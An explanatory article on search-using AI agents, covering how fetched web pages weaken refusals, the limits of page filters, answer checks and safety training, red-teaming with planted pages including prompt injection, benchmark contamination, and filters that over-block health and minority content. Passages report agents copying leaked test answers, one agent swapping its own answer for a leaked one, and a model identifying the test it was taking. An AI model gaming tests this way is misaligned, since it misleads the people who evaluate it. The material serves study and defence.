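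In one case, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a complete one after it fetched a fire-safety page about evacuating a building when a threat arrives. It added a note that such threats are illegal. The page contained no threat to copy.

Nawal and colleagues think a page on the topic leads the model to draw on related material already in its weights. They checked this in two Qwen models, using cases where a warning page had made the answer more harmful. About 90% of the three-word sequences in those answers didn't appear on the page.

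They then altered the pages in 50 such cases for each model. In the 7-billion-weight model, the probability of opening with a refusal was 83 per cent with no page and 18 per cent with the warning page. Replacing the topic's key terms with neutral ones but keeping the warnings raised the probability to 65 per cent. With an unrelated page of the same length, it was 77 per cent. The researchers chose cases in which the effect had occurred, so the drop to 18 per cent isn't typical, but the comparison is good evidence that the page's topic matters more than its warnings. Unrelated pages didn't raise the average score of the eight models.

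This is a problem for page filters, because a search engine is designed to find pages on the topic. Any sensible filter for hazardous text should allow the hospital's page on organophosphate poisoning, but that page could make an assistant less likely to refuse if a user asked how to make those compounds more toxic.

A model that never learned the chemistry should have less to draw on. With warning pages, the 14-billion-weight model averaged 4.15 on requests it could fulfil from its weights when researchers bypassed its refusals, and 2.25 on requests it couldn't. Removing hazardous text from pretraining may limit this effect, though a search can still supply the missing facts if they are on the page.

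### Filtering queries and pages after a harmful request

Two papers on search agents are titled *SafeSearch*. The one by Zhan and colleagues, whose training method appeared earlier, covers users who make harmful requests, and the other covers users who ask harmless questions and get a bad page. Neither is about Google's filter for explicit results.

Zhan and colleagues trained agents only to answer correctly, then tested a query filter, which skips unsafe searches, and a document filter, which removes unsafe results. They counted an answer as harmful if a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, labeled it unsafe. The harmful requests came from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, StrongREJECT and WildTeaming, which disguises its requests with role play and similar tricks. The table gives the share of harmful answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion weights.

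| Version of the model | Redteaming Resistance (%) | StrongREJECT (%) | WildTeaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 |
| Search agent trained for correct answers | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| The same agent with a query filter | 30.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 |
| The same agent with a document filter | 31.7 | 35.2 | 85.7 |

The query filter did slightly better, but on the first two sets the filtered agent still gave about twice as many harmful answers as the original model. Skipping a search doesn't make the model refuse, because it still has the request, its instructions as a search agent and what it learned in training. A smaller Qwen model gave similar results, except that the query filter cut its harmful answers on StrongREJECT by 8 points, to 55.3 per cent.

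The query filter lowered the helpfulness score of safe answers in five of six comparisons. The document filter lowered it in three and raised it in three, always by a small amount. The paper's statement that the filters typically made safe answers less helpful therefore fits the query filter better than the document filter.

These experiments may underestimate how much document filters help. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains few step-by-step instructions for crime, so a document filter had little to remove. On the open web, it would have more harmful pages to remove, but it would also have to recognise them.

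Nawal and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on real web pages. It flagged 39.4 per cent of the pages that fulfilled a harmful request and 18.8 per cent of the pages that opposed it. A page filter built on it would therefore miss most of the pages that fulfilled harmful requests and remove nearly a fifth of those that opposed them.

The classifier did much better when it saw the request and the page together, stopping 86.1 per cent of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless ones. But it flagged 97.1 per cent of the harmful requests when it saw the request alone, so adding the page did not help. When the researchers replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, the classifier stopped only 35.0 per cent of the pairs. Someone who hides their purpose by asking for a summary would usually get the page through.

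Shortening the pages didn't solve the problem either. Six models complied with 22.2 per cent of the requests when given no page and 46.9 per cent when given a full one. Giving them a 400-word summary instead lowered the rate to 38.9 per cent. Giving them only the passages most relevant to the request lowered it only to 45.4 per cent, presumably because those passages are the most closely on topic.

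### Filtering unreliable pages after a harmless question

A page filter is more likely to prevent harm when the user wants nothing harmful. *SafeSearch: Automated Red-Teaming of LLM-Based Search Agents* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had found on an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. Removing the page from the search results would probably have prevented the loss.

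The researchers traced 4.3 per cent of a sample of 8,933 highly ranked search results to content farms or similar sites, so such pages aren't rare. They also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Searching reversed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of them, often leading it to accept a risky or unproven treatment.

For their main test, Dong and colleagues wrote 300 harmless questions and planted one invented web page among the real search results for each. Each page was meant to cause one of five kinds of harm: hidden advertising, bias, misinformation, harmful output or prompt injection. An attack succeeded if another model judged that the answer showed the intended harm.

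The researchers tested 17 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. When the software searched for the user's exact words and gave the model the results, attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time and those on GPT-5 18.4 per cent. When the models could choose their own searches, the rates fell to 77.8 and 5.0 per cent. The planted page appeared only in the first set of results, so further searches gave a model a chance to find better sources. These rates don't apply to ordinary browsing, because the researchers kept only questions on which the planted page had already misled a small Qwen agent.

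GPT-4.1-mini then examined the results and removed pages it judged unreliable before an agent saw them. This filter caught 44.2 per cent of the bad pages and roughly halved the success rate of the attacks on two agents. That is close to what one would expect, because if an agent follows the remaining planted pages as often as before, about 56 per cent of the successful attacks remain.

Even a mediocre page filter is worth having against planted pages, because removing the page usually removes the harm. When the user's request is itself harmful, most of the harm remains after filtering, because the user still wants the answer and the model may be able to write it without the page.

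The filter could be less effective against real attackers, because it mostly caught pages that looked suspicious and the researchers hadn't tried to make the planted pages hard to detect. Recall also doesn't measure how many sound pages a filter discards. Discarding them could make answers less safe as well as less useful, because agents that received fewer search results followed the planted page more often. Any bad page the filter missed might then have more influence over the answer.

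Telling the agent to be careful takes fewer resources than running a filter, but it worked poorly here. Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites had little effect, even though GPT-4.1-mini could identify some of the same pages when that was its only task. Safety instructions also had uneven results after harmful requests. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the instructions raised one Llama agent's refusal rate from 61 to 82 per cent, the same as the model's rate without search, but one Mistral agent's rate went from 57 to 55 per cent.

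### Checking the finished answer

Nawal and colleagues also tested a check on the model's answers, which covers harmful text whether it comes from the model's weights or from web pages. They gave Llama Guard 3 each request with the model's answer and counted every flagged answer as a refusal.

| How the page reached the model | Harmful compliance before the check (%) | After the check (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
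|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6 | 3.6 | 7–9 |
| Pasted into the prompt | 37.9 | 5.0 | 14–18 |
| Fetched for the request | 46.4 | 5.1 | 21–25 |
| Fetched one message earlier | 38.1 | 4.3 | 15–19 |

The check caught about 89 per cent of the harmful answers from agents that fetched a page for the request, and about 85 per cent of those from models without a page. More of the agents' harmful answers still got through, because the agents had produced more to begin with.

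Those gains came with many more false positives, perhaps because safe answers based on a page discuss the harmful subject in more detail. A careful explanation of why something is illegal uses much of the same vocabulary as an answer that helps somebody do it, so a classifier may be more likely to flag it by mistake than a flat refusal.

Every request in this test was harmful, so the false positives were acceptable answers to harmful requests. The 21 to 25 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the check would block answers to ordinary questions. The check might block answers for a nurse asking about a dangerous drug interaction more often than for a tourist asking about trains, but a developer would have to test it on questions like theirs to find out.

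### Training the model to search safely

Training can change how a model responds to a request and to the pages it finds, whereas a page filter changes only which pages it gets. Zhan and colleagues trained their agents on 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 harmful requests. For a harmful request, an unsafe answer received a reward of −1.5 and a safe one received 1 to 4, depending on how helpful it was. A safe answer could be helpful by explaining the law or suggesting a legitimate alternative. Each safe search query added at most 0.01 to the reward, and each unsafe one subtracted at most 0.035.

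The researchers also removed parts of this reward to find out what each contributed. The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark. The helpfulness score covers only the safe answers.

| What training rewarded | Harmful answers (%) | Helpfulness (1–4) | Requests on which it searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4 | 2.55 | 72.8 |
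| Correct and safe answers | 3.0 | 1.84 | 15.3 |
| Correct and safe answers, safe queries | 2.6 | 1.81 | 31.9 |
| Correct, safe and helpful answers | 8.9 | 2.42 | 41.9 |
| All of these | 2.2 | 2.69 | 21.8 |

A reward for safe answers alone cut the share of harmful answers to 3.0 per cent, but mostly because the model refused outright and seldom searched, which made its safe answers less useful. Rewarding helpfulness as well led the model to search and explain more, and the share of harmful answers rose to 8.9 per cent. Adding the query reward removed that increase and made the safe answers even more helpful.

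The full method also reduced harmful answers from 36.3 to 0.2 per cent on StrongREJECT and from 87.3 to 1.9 per cent on WildTeaming. The agent scored 54.9 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary questions, both with and without the safety rewards. It scored slightly higher with the rewards on two harder sets.

The smaller model, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, learned much less. It still gave harmful answers to 14.3 per cent of requests on the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, 15.0 per cent on StrongREJECT and 48.9 per cent on WildTeaming. These rates are much lower than when the same model was trained only for correctness, but a developer could hardly release it without another safeguard.

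Even the 7-billion-weight results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. GPT-OSS-20B both supplied the safety rewards in training and judged the test answers, so the agent may have learned partly to give answers that GPT-OSS-20B rates as safe, even when they aren't. The harmful training requests also came from WildTeaming, though from a separate part of it than the test requests. The other two test sets better measure how the agent handles unfamiliar requests, and it did well on both.

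Zhan and colleagues trained the agent to handle harmful requests, but didn't test it with harmless questions and planted pages. An agent that has learned to refuse a request for malware could still recommend a scam site to someone who only wants a code library. A developer would still need a page filter for unreliable sources and an answer check for harmful requests that the training doesn't cover. None of these experiments combined the training, the filter and the check, so it is unknown how much protection they would give together or how many good answers they would block.

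## How do search filters keep test scores honest?

Search filters keep test scores honest by removing pages that contain the test's answers. Without a filter, an agent may copy an answer it was supposed to work out, and testers can't tell the difference from the score. Blocking sites known to hold answers helps, but copies turn up in so many other places that testers also need to check what the agent read.

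Suppose a test asks which of four drugs is safe for a patient with a certain kidney disease. The researchers who wrote the test have posted its questions and answers on Hugging Face for other researchers to use. An agent searches for the words of the question, finds the file and copies the answer, C. It gets the same score as an agent that found the prescribing guidelines and worked out the answer from them.

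Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, define the problem as a search that returns clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself. By this definition, the prescribing guidelines are fair to use even if they state the answer, because they don't come from the test. In one of the paper's examples, an agent from the AI search company Perplexity worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the test, and submitted that one instead.

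### The sites that WebGPT couldn't read

OpenAI guarded against this in 2021, when it trained WebGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that searched with Microsoft's Bing. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit, and one evaluation compared the model's answers with the forum's highest-voted ones. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) removed all search results and links to reddit.com and to quora.com, another question-and-answer site, to stop the model copying from them. People preferred WebGPT's answer 69 per cent of the time. Without the exclusions, that figure would mean little, because the model could have opened the Reddit thread and repeated the answer it was competing with.

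The researchers also checked the text of pages. If a page shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer, the model received an error message instead of the page. This rule can catch copies on sites that aren't blocked. But it misses paraphrases and translations, and it can remove a useful page that repeats the question's wording.

### How often agents find the answers

Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity agents on three public tests and checked the addresses of the pages the agents retrieved to find copies of the tests on Hugging Face. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4 per cent of the questions. The rate was about 1 per cent on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 2 to 4 per cent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

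On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on questions they had found copies of, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15 per cent. If that means percentage points, the leak raised the score on the whole exam by only about half a point (3.4 per cent of 15), which matters mainly when two models are nearly tied.

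The rate depends on the search tool as well as the test. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The check also covered only Hugging Face, so it missed any copies elsewhere.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for copies of test questions across the web. They gave six medical tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba that records its queries and the pages it visits. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then checked the retrieved text and counted a leak only if the text contained both the question's exact wording and the correct answer.

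| Test | Year | Questions | Leaked answers retrieved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2021 | 544 | 42 | 7.7 |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 | 3.0 |
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 2025 | 149 | 3 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9 |

MedMCQA takes its questions from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, and exam-preparation sites and forums repost them freely. The 2,089 questions are the longer half of the set, so the rate for the shorter half could differ. In a hand-checked sample of Medbullets questions, the judge missed about one leak in six, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

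These leaks had only a small effect on the scores. On MedMCQA, the agent was right about 95 per cent of the time when it had retrieved a leaked answer. But it also did well on the other questions, so leaving out all 507 of the leaked questions would lower its score only from 87 to about 85 per cent. The leaks could have inflated the score more if the leaked questions were harder than the rest.

The paper's headline claim, that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4 per cent, is less convincing. It appears to come from the Humanity's Last Exam questions, on which the agent scored 24.8 per cent overall and 20.8 per cent where its search results contained no suspicious address. The two scores cover different sets of questions, and nobody reran the questions with the leaks blocked. The agent retrieved only three leaked answers among the 149 questions, which could have added 2 points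 at most.

For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, so the leaks can't have helped it much. A leak can raise a score only on questions that the agent would otherwise get wrong, so leaks are a bigger concern for hard tests.

### Why blocking sites isn't enough

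When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face for whole tests, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell only modestly. Limiting the search to pages older than the test also lowered scores, most visibly for Perplexity's deep research agent on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer pages include reposts of the questions, discussions, and papers that quote examples, but also legitimate new sources, so the drop doesn't measure copying alone. The date filter could also have let some newer pages through, because some pages lack the dates it relied on.

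Copies of a test often lack the protections its authors attached. Hugging Face restricts access to the official files for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, but people with access have posted unrestricted copies. Test authors may also include a canary string, a distinctive run of characters that developers can search for to remove tests from training text. Han and colleagues found copies with the string deleted.

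Wang and colleagues' list of suspicious addresses suggests how far copies spread. It includes flashcard sites, homework services, document-sharing sites, Facebook pages and a research paper that reproduced test questions. Blocking all of these would also remove pages with no leaked answers. For MedMCQA, the list flagged search results for 1,556 questions, but the agent retrieved leaked answers for only 507. The agent didn't open every flagged page, so it may have missed some leaked answers.

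An allowlist can also fail if it includes the source of a test's questions. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when they gave 100 MedQA questions to Valyu, a commercial agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, the index of medical papers. They then tried 100 questions from PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks for 65 of them according to the paper's appendix, or 78 per cent according to its main text. The medical allowlist in OpenAI's sample code includes PubMed, so it would have left the same gap.

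### Private tests, fixed collections and search logs

Keeping a test private prevents people from posting its answers, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this blocks only one of five ways answers reach a model. The model may have trained on the documents used to write the questions. It may already know the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or recognise a familiar pattern of question without doing the reasoning. It can also find the answer during the test. With live web search, an agent's queries can also reveal the wording of a private question to an outside search company.

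A fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus gives testers much more control than a blocklist. They can search every document for copies of the questions, and a copy they remove can't reappear at a new address. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations in October 2026 as a safety measure, which should also stop agents from finding test answers online. But a fixed collection doesn't help if the answers are already in the model's weights. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 public tests and found that some base models, which developers release for others to train further, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

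Search logs can reveal leaks that the filters missed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a recheck of its BrowseComp results, in which an improved detection program flagged 11 answers from a version where several agents worked together. Anthropic added the leaks to its blocklist and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The same recheck for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 11 answers, but the second run got only 5 right.

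The reruns suggest that a model that copies an answer could often have found it without copying. For single-agent versions, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which takes less compute but probably makes the model look slightly worse than it is.

Inspecting logs catches only the leaks that the reviewer recognises, and Anthropic's original program had missed all of these. It also requires access to the logs. Commercial deep research agents often show customers only a report and a list of web addresses, so an outside tester may be unable to see which page supplied the answer. Agents may also seek out answers deliberately. In 2026, according to the technology site The Decoder, a Claude model worked out which web test it was taking.

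Test makers can't certify in advance that no agent will ever find the answers. Telling agents not to look isn't enough, since the result would then depend on whether they obey. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to review the record of each run and publish what they find with the score. The researchers had two people check 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and none of the documents addressed all five routes, although the checkers often disagreed about individual entries.

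### Finding an answer or confirming one

Even with every copy blocked, an agent can earn credit on a search test for what it remembers. Suppose a question describes a small college through a dozen obscure clues. An agent that remembers a likely college can search for its name and stop when a page matches the clues, while an agent without that memory has to follow the clues from page to page. Both get the point, but only the second has shown that it can find something unfamiliar.

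*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp questions without any search tools, giving them four attempts at each question. MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly at least once.

The researchers then gave six models a search tool for the BrowseComp-Plus collection, but deleted the documents that supported the correct answers. The models' average score fell from 26.1 per cent without search to 6.2 per cent with it. In ordinary runs on this collection, more than half of the queries came from the models' own guesses, so the researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect and struggle when nothing confirms it. That is plausible, but part of the fall may reflect good behaviour, since a model that declines to give an unsupported answer also scores 0.

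To reduce how much models could rely on memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Reviewers discarded any question that could be answered from older pages. Every model scored below 2 per cent without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 per cent, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 per cent on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the results for individual models show drops of about 14 to 36.

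People solved 30 per cent of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31 per cent of the new ones, which is good evidence that the new questions aren't simply harder to research. The ranking of models also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last place to sixth and GLM 5.1 falling from fourth to seventh. A customer choosing an agent to follow recent events would learn more from the new ranking.

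Questions don't stay fresh, because later models may train on the same facts. Publishing the test also makes it searchable. The new questions are on Hugging Face, and the paper prints two of them with their answers, so a tester who uses live search would have to block both sources or keep writing new questions.

### What a blocklist does to the meaning of a score

An agent that can't open Hugging Face, Reddit or GitHub during a test differs slightly from the product customers use. If a programmer asks why a program keeps crashing, the best explanation may be on GitHub, so a score obtained with GitHub blocked could understate how useful the agent is. The score could also overstate the agent's usefulness if the blocked sites contain bad advice that would mislead it in ordinary use.

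Copying is a problem for the tester, but not necessarily for the user. A medical student who asks an exam question may be satisfied with a correct answer copied from a flashcard site. The tester wants to know how the agent would handle a patient whose case nobody has posted online, and a copied answer doesn't show that.

A tester can run the questions with and without the blocklist and publish both scores, along with the list. Anthropic included its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam in the report on Opus 4.6, so other developers can test with the same list. If two developers block different sites, a gap of a point or two between their models may come from the difference between the lists.

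Blocking a site removes its legitimate help along with any answers a model could copy, so the difference between the filtered and unfiltered scores reflects more than copying. A tester can narrow that difference by using a text match like WebGPT's ten-word rule to remove only the pages that repeat a question or its answer, instead of blocking whole sites. The test is then closer to what customers get, although someone still has to check the logs for reworded copies.

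## What useful knowledge is blocked by mistake?

Filters mistakenly block useful material, including sexual-health advice, medical and legal documents, news reports about violence, and writing by and about minorities. Crude word lists cause some of these losses. But even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless pages than hazardous ones when hazardous pages are rare, because it checks so many more harmless pages.

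### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless pages

As an illustration, suppose a stored web holds 1,000,000 pages, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A classifier with 95 per cent recall blocks 950 of the hazardous pages. If its false-positive rate is 2 per cent, it also blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless pages. Only 950 of the 20,930 blocked pages are then hazardous, a precision of about 4.5 per cent.

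If p is the share of pages that are hazardous, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = rp ÷ [rp + f(1 − p)]

Better recall would barely improve precision. Even a classifier that caught all 1,000 hazardous pages would have a precision of only 4.8 per cent. To reach 50 per cent precision with the original recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

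A developer can instead run a second check on the 20,930 pages and block only those that fail both checks. If the second check has 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, 855 hazardous and 999 harmless pages remain blocked, and precision rises to about 46 per cent. But 145 hazardous pages get through instead of 50.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. Two classifiers that both react to virus names will tend to misjudge the same virology papers. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the first one's false positives, 9,990 harmless pages would stay blocked, and precision would be about 8 per cent.

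A study for the US Department of Justice found a similar pattern in real pornography filters, using data from 2005 and 2006. Philip Stark, the statistician who designed its experiments, reports in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* that about 1.1 per cent of random pages from Google's and Microsoft's search indexes were adult entertainment. The strictest filter blocked 91 per cent of the adult pages but also 23 to 24 per cent of the clean ones, or 22 or 23 clean pages for every adult page. Another filter, SafeEyes, blocked about 84 per cent of the adult pages and about 3 per cent of the clean ones, or three or four clean pages for every adult page.

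In the results of the most popular searches, the strictest filter blocked only about 1.1 clean pages for every adult one. It still blocked about 20 per cent of the clean results, but there were far more adult pages to block, at 14 per cent of all results. A filter's precision therefore depends on the query. When someone asks how to treat insecticide poisoning and every result comes from a hospital or a health agency, any page the filter blocks is blocked by mistake.

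### Health pages and the school filters of 2002

US schools and libraries were using pornography filters long before AI models searched the web. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002), in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, imitated teenagers' searches. They collected 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic ones from results for 24 health topics and six pornography searches. They then tested seven blocking products on these sites at up to three levels of strictness.

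| Setting | Health sites blocked (%) | Pornographic sites blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4 | 87 |
| Moderate | 5 | 90 |
| Most restrictive | 24 | 91 |

At the strictest setting, the average product blocked about five more of the pornographic sites than at the moderate setting, and about 470 more of the health sites. The choice of product mattered much less. At the loosest setting, the share of health sites blocked ranged from 0.6 per cent to 2.3 per cent across products.

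Block rates were much higher than these averages for some subjects. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10 per cent of the health sites that came up for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". At the moderate setting they blocked 20 to 27 per cent, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002). Richardson also pointed out that the people least likely to have the internet at home were at highest risk of some of the illnesses they might want to look up, so the blocking affected those who most needed the library's computer.

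Those products are long gone and the web has changed, so the rates are weak evidence about current filters. But at least one school blocklist was later used to filter AI training data. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a large collection of web text whose adult filter started from the UT1 blocklist. Schools usually use UT1 to control internet access, and its adult section had about 3.7 million entries.

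### What a word list removed from C4

C4 is a collection of English web text that many developers have used for pretraining. Its creators discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex", so one use of the word was enough to remove a page about contraception.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) grouped 100,000 of the discarded documents by vocabulary. Only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, health, law and politics. The list clearly removed a lot besides pornography, but the remaining 69 per cent isn't an error rate, because some of those documents may have been hateful or obscene.

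The researchers also used a classifier to estimate each document's dialect. The list had removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in white-aligned English. They also read a small sample of 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" and 22 per cent of those that mentioned "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

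The dialect figures need some caution because some of the "African American English" that the word list removed was probably junk. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), three native speakers of African American Language (the paper's term) read texts from C4 that a dialect classifier had picked out. They found features of the dialect in only 23 to 45 per cent of the texts, and least often where the classifier was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers.

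Even so, the word list does seem to have made the dialect itself rarer in C4. The researchers looked for 17 grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he at home", and found every one less often in the version filtered with the word list than in the version filtered without it.

### Audits of newer filters

A filter that blocks pages by subject can easily remove more text that discusses harm than text that encourages it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes "topical" pages, such as a guide to suicide prevention, from "toxic" pages, which encourage the harm. In three large web collections, including C4, toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of the text and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6 per cent.

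The team trained a classifier called HarmFormer to tell them apart, and most of its false positives were pages that merely reported an incident. Its precision was 92 per cent on sexual content but only 59 per cent on hate and violence. A news article about a racist attack may quote the attacker at length, which makes it look much like hate speech.

Word lists and classifiers also remove mentions of some groups of people more often than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much training text, and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. C4's word list removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. A toxicity classifier from Dolma, a more recent collection, removed 0.9 and 0.3 per cent respectively.

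Part of that gap may not be a mistake. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions disappeared was pornographic actor, which a developer who wants to remove pornography would expect. A difference in removal rates shows where to look for over-blocking, but someone has to read the text to find out whether the filter was wrong.

What gets lost also depends on which filter a developer chooses. Only 36 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged as harmful were also flagged by a second classifier in the same test. The filters that removed the most text were quality filters, which don't look for harm but keep documents that resemble a preferred source. One based on Wikipedia removed 15 per cent of the sentences, but kept about 90 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Another, based on pages that Reddit users had recommended, removed 45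 per cent of the sentences but kept about 69 per cent of the flagged ones.

Quality filters can remove dialect and slang even when nobody considers them harmful. In *Data Caricatures*, 13 of 16 automated filters for language, toxicity or quality were more likely to remove African American Language than white mainstream English, although the researchers again relied on the dialect classifier to select the texts. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well a model predicted a term correlated with the term's quality scores but not with its toxicity scores. This doesn't establish cause, but it suggests that relaxing the toxicity filter might not bring the slang back.

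In the most recent of these audits, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters and three answer-checking models on Common Crawl sentences. Among the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8 per cent of transgender mentions and 48.5 per cent of cisgender ones. Limiting the rates to these sentences can create a gap even when the word list flags the same number of sentences about each group. Suppose it flags 50 sentences about each of two groups. If the other filters flag 50 more about the first group and none about the second, the word list's rate will be 50 per cent for the first group and 100 per cent for the second.

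The answer-checking models provide better evidence, because the researchers didn't use them to select the sentences. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1 per cent of the transgender mentions and 21.5 per cent of the cisgender ones, and the other two models also flagged a higher share of the transgender mentions. These rates still don't apply to the web as a whole.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' error rate either. It also depends on what the readers thought worth keeping. They would have kept a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged, and few people would object. The researchers also list an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad among the sentences worth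 keeping, because they think removing it would make sex workers less visible, but many developers would say the filter was right to block it.

None of these audits tested a live search tool. A search filter's error rate could be higher or lower than the rates they found, depending on what users ask and which pages the search engine has already dropped.

### What toxicity filtering does to a model's abilities

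Removing toxic text can make a model less useful even when the filter makes no mistakes. A model that has seen little abuse may be poor at recognising it, which matters if a website uses the model to moderate comments. Such a model may also be harder to make polite, according to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers trained small models, with about 1 billion weights, on the same amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum where abuse is common, which made up 0 to 25 per cent of the training text. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, chiefly steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes.

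Steering works badly if the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something else. Li and colleagues measure this as

entanglement of feature i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language, pushing 10 units away from toxicity also moves the model 8 units along the medical direction. In a toy model, entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of a rare feature. They expected more toxic text to separate toxicity from other concepts in the same way.

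The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training text was 10 per cent 4chan. Another program scored the toxicity of their responses to two sets of prompts from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
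| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets than the C4 model with medium steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. Strong steering made the 4chan model the least toxic of all but also much less fluent, with its loss rising to 3.23.

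Other results in the same paper count against leaving toxic text in. The 4chan model was clearly more toxic when untreated, so the method would be risky for an open-weight model, whose users can leave the steering off. Supervised fine-tuning, a more common treatment, benefited very little from the 4chan text, with a toxicity score on ToxiGen of 39.3 without the text and 37.6 with it. But training on pairs of better and worse answers benefited much more, as adding 4chan text lowered the score from 38.9 to 27.5. The benefit under steering shrank once 4chan supplied more than 10 per cent of the text.

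The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Without steering, about 80 per cent of the attacks succeeded against each model. With strong steering, 46 per cent succeeded against the C4 model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts, some of which could be due to chance.

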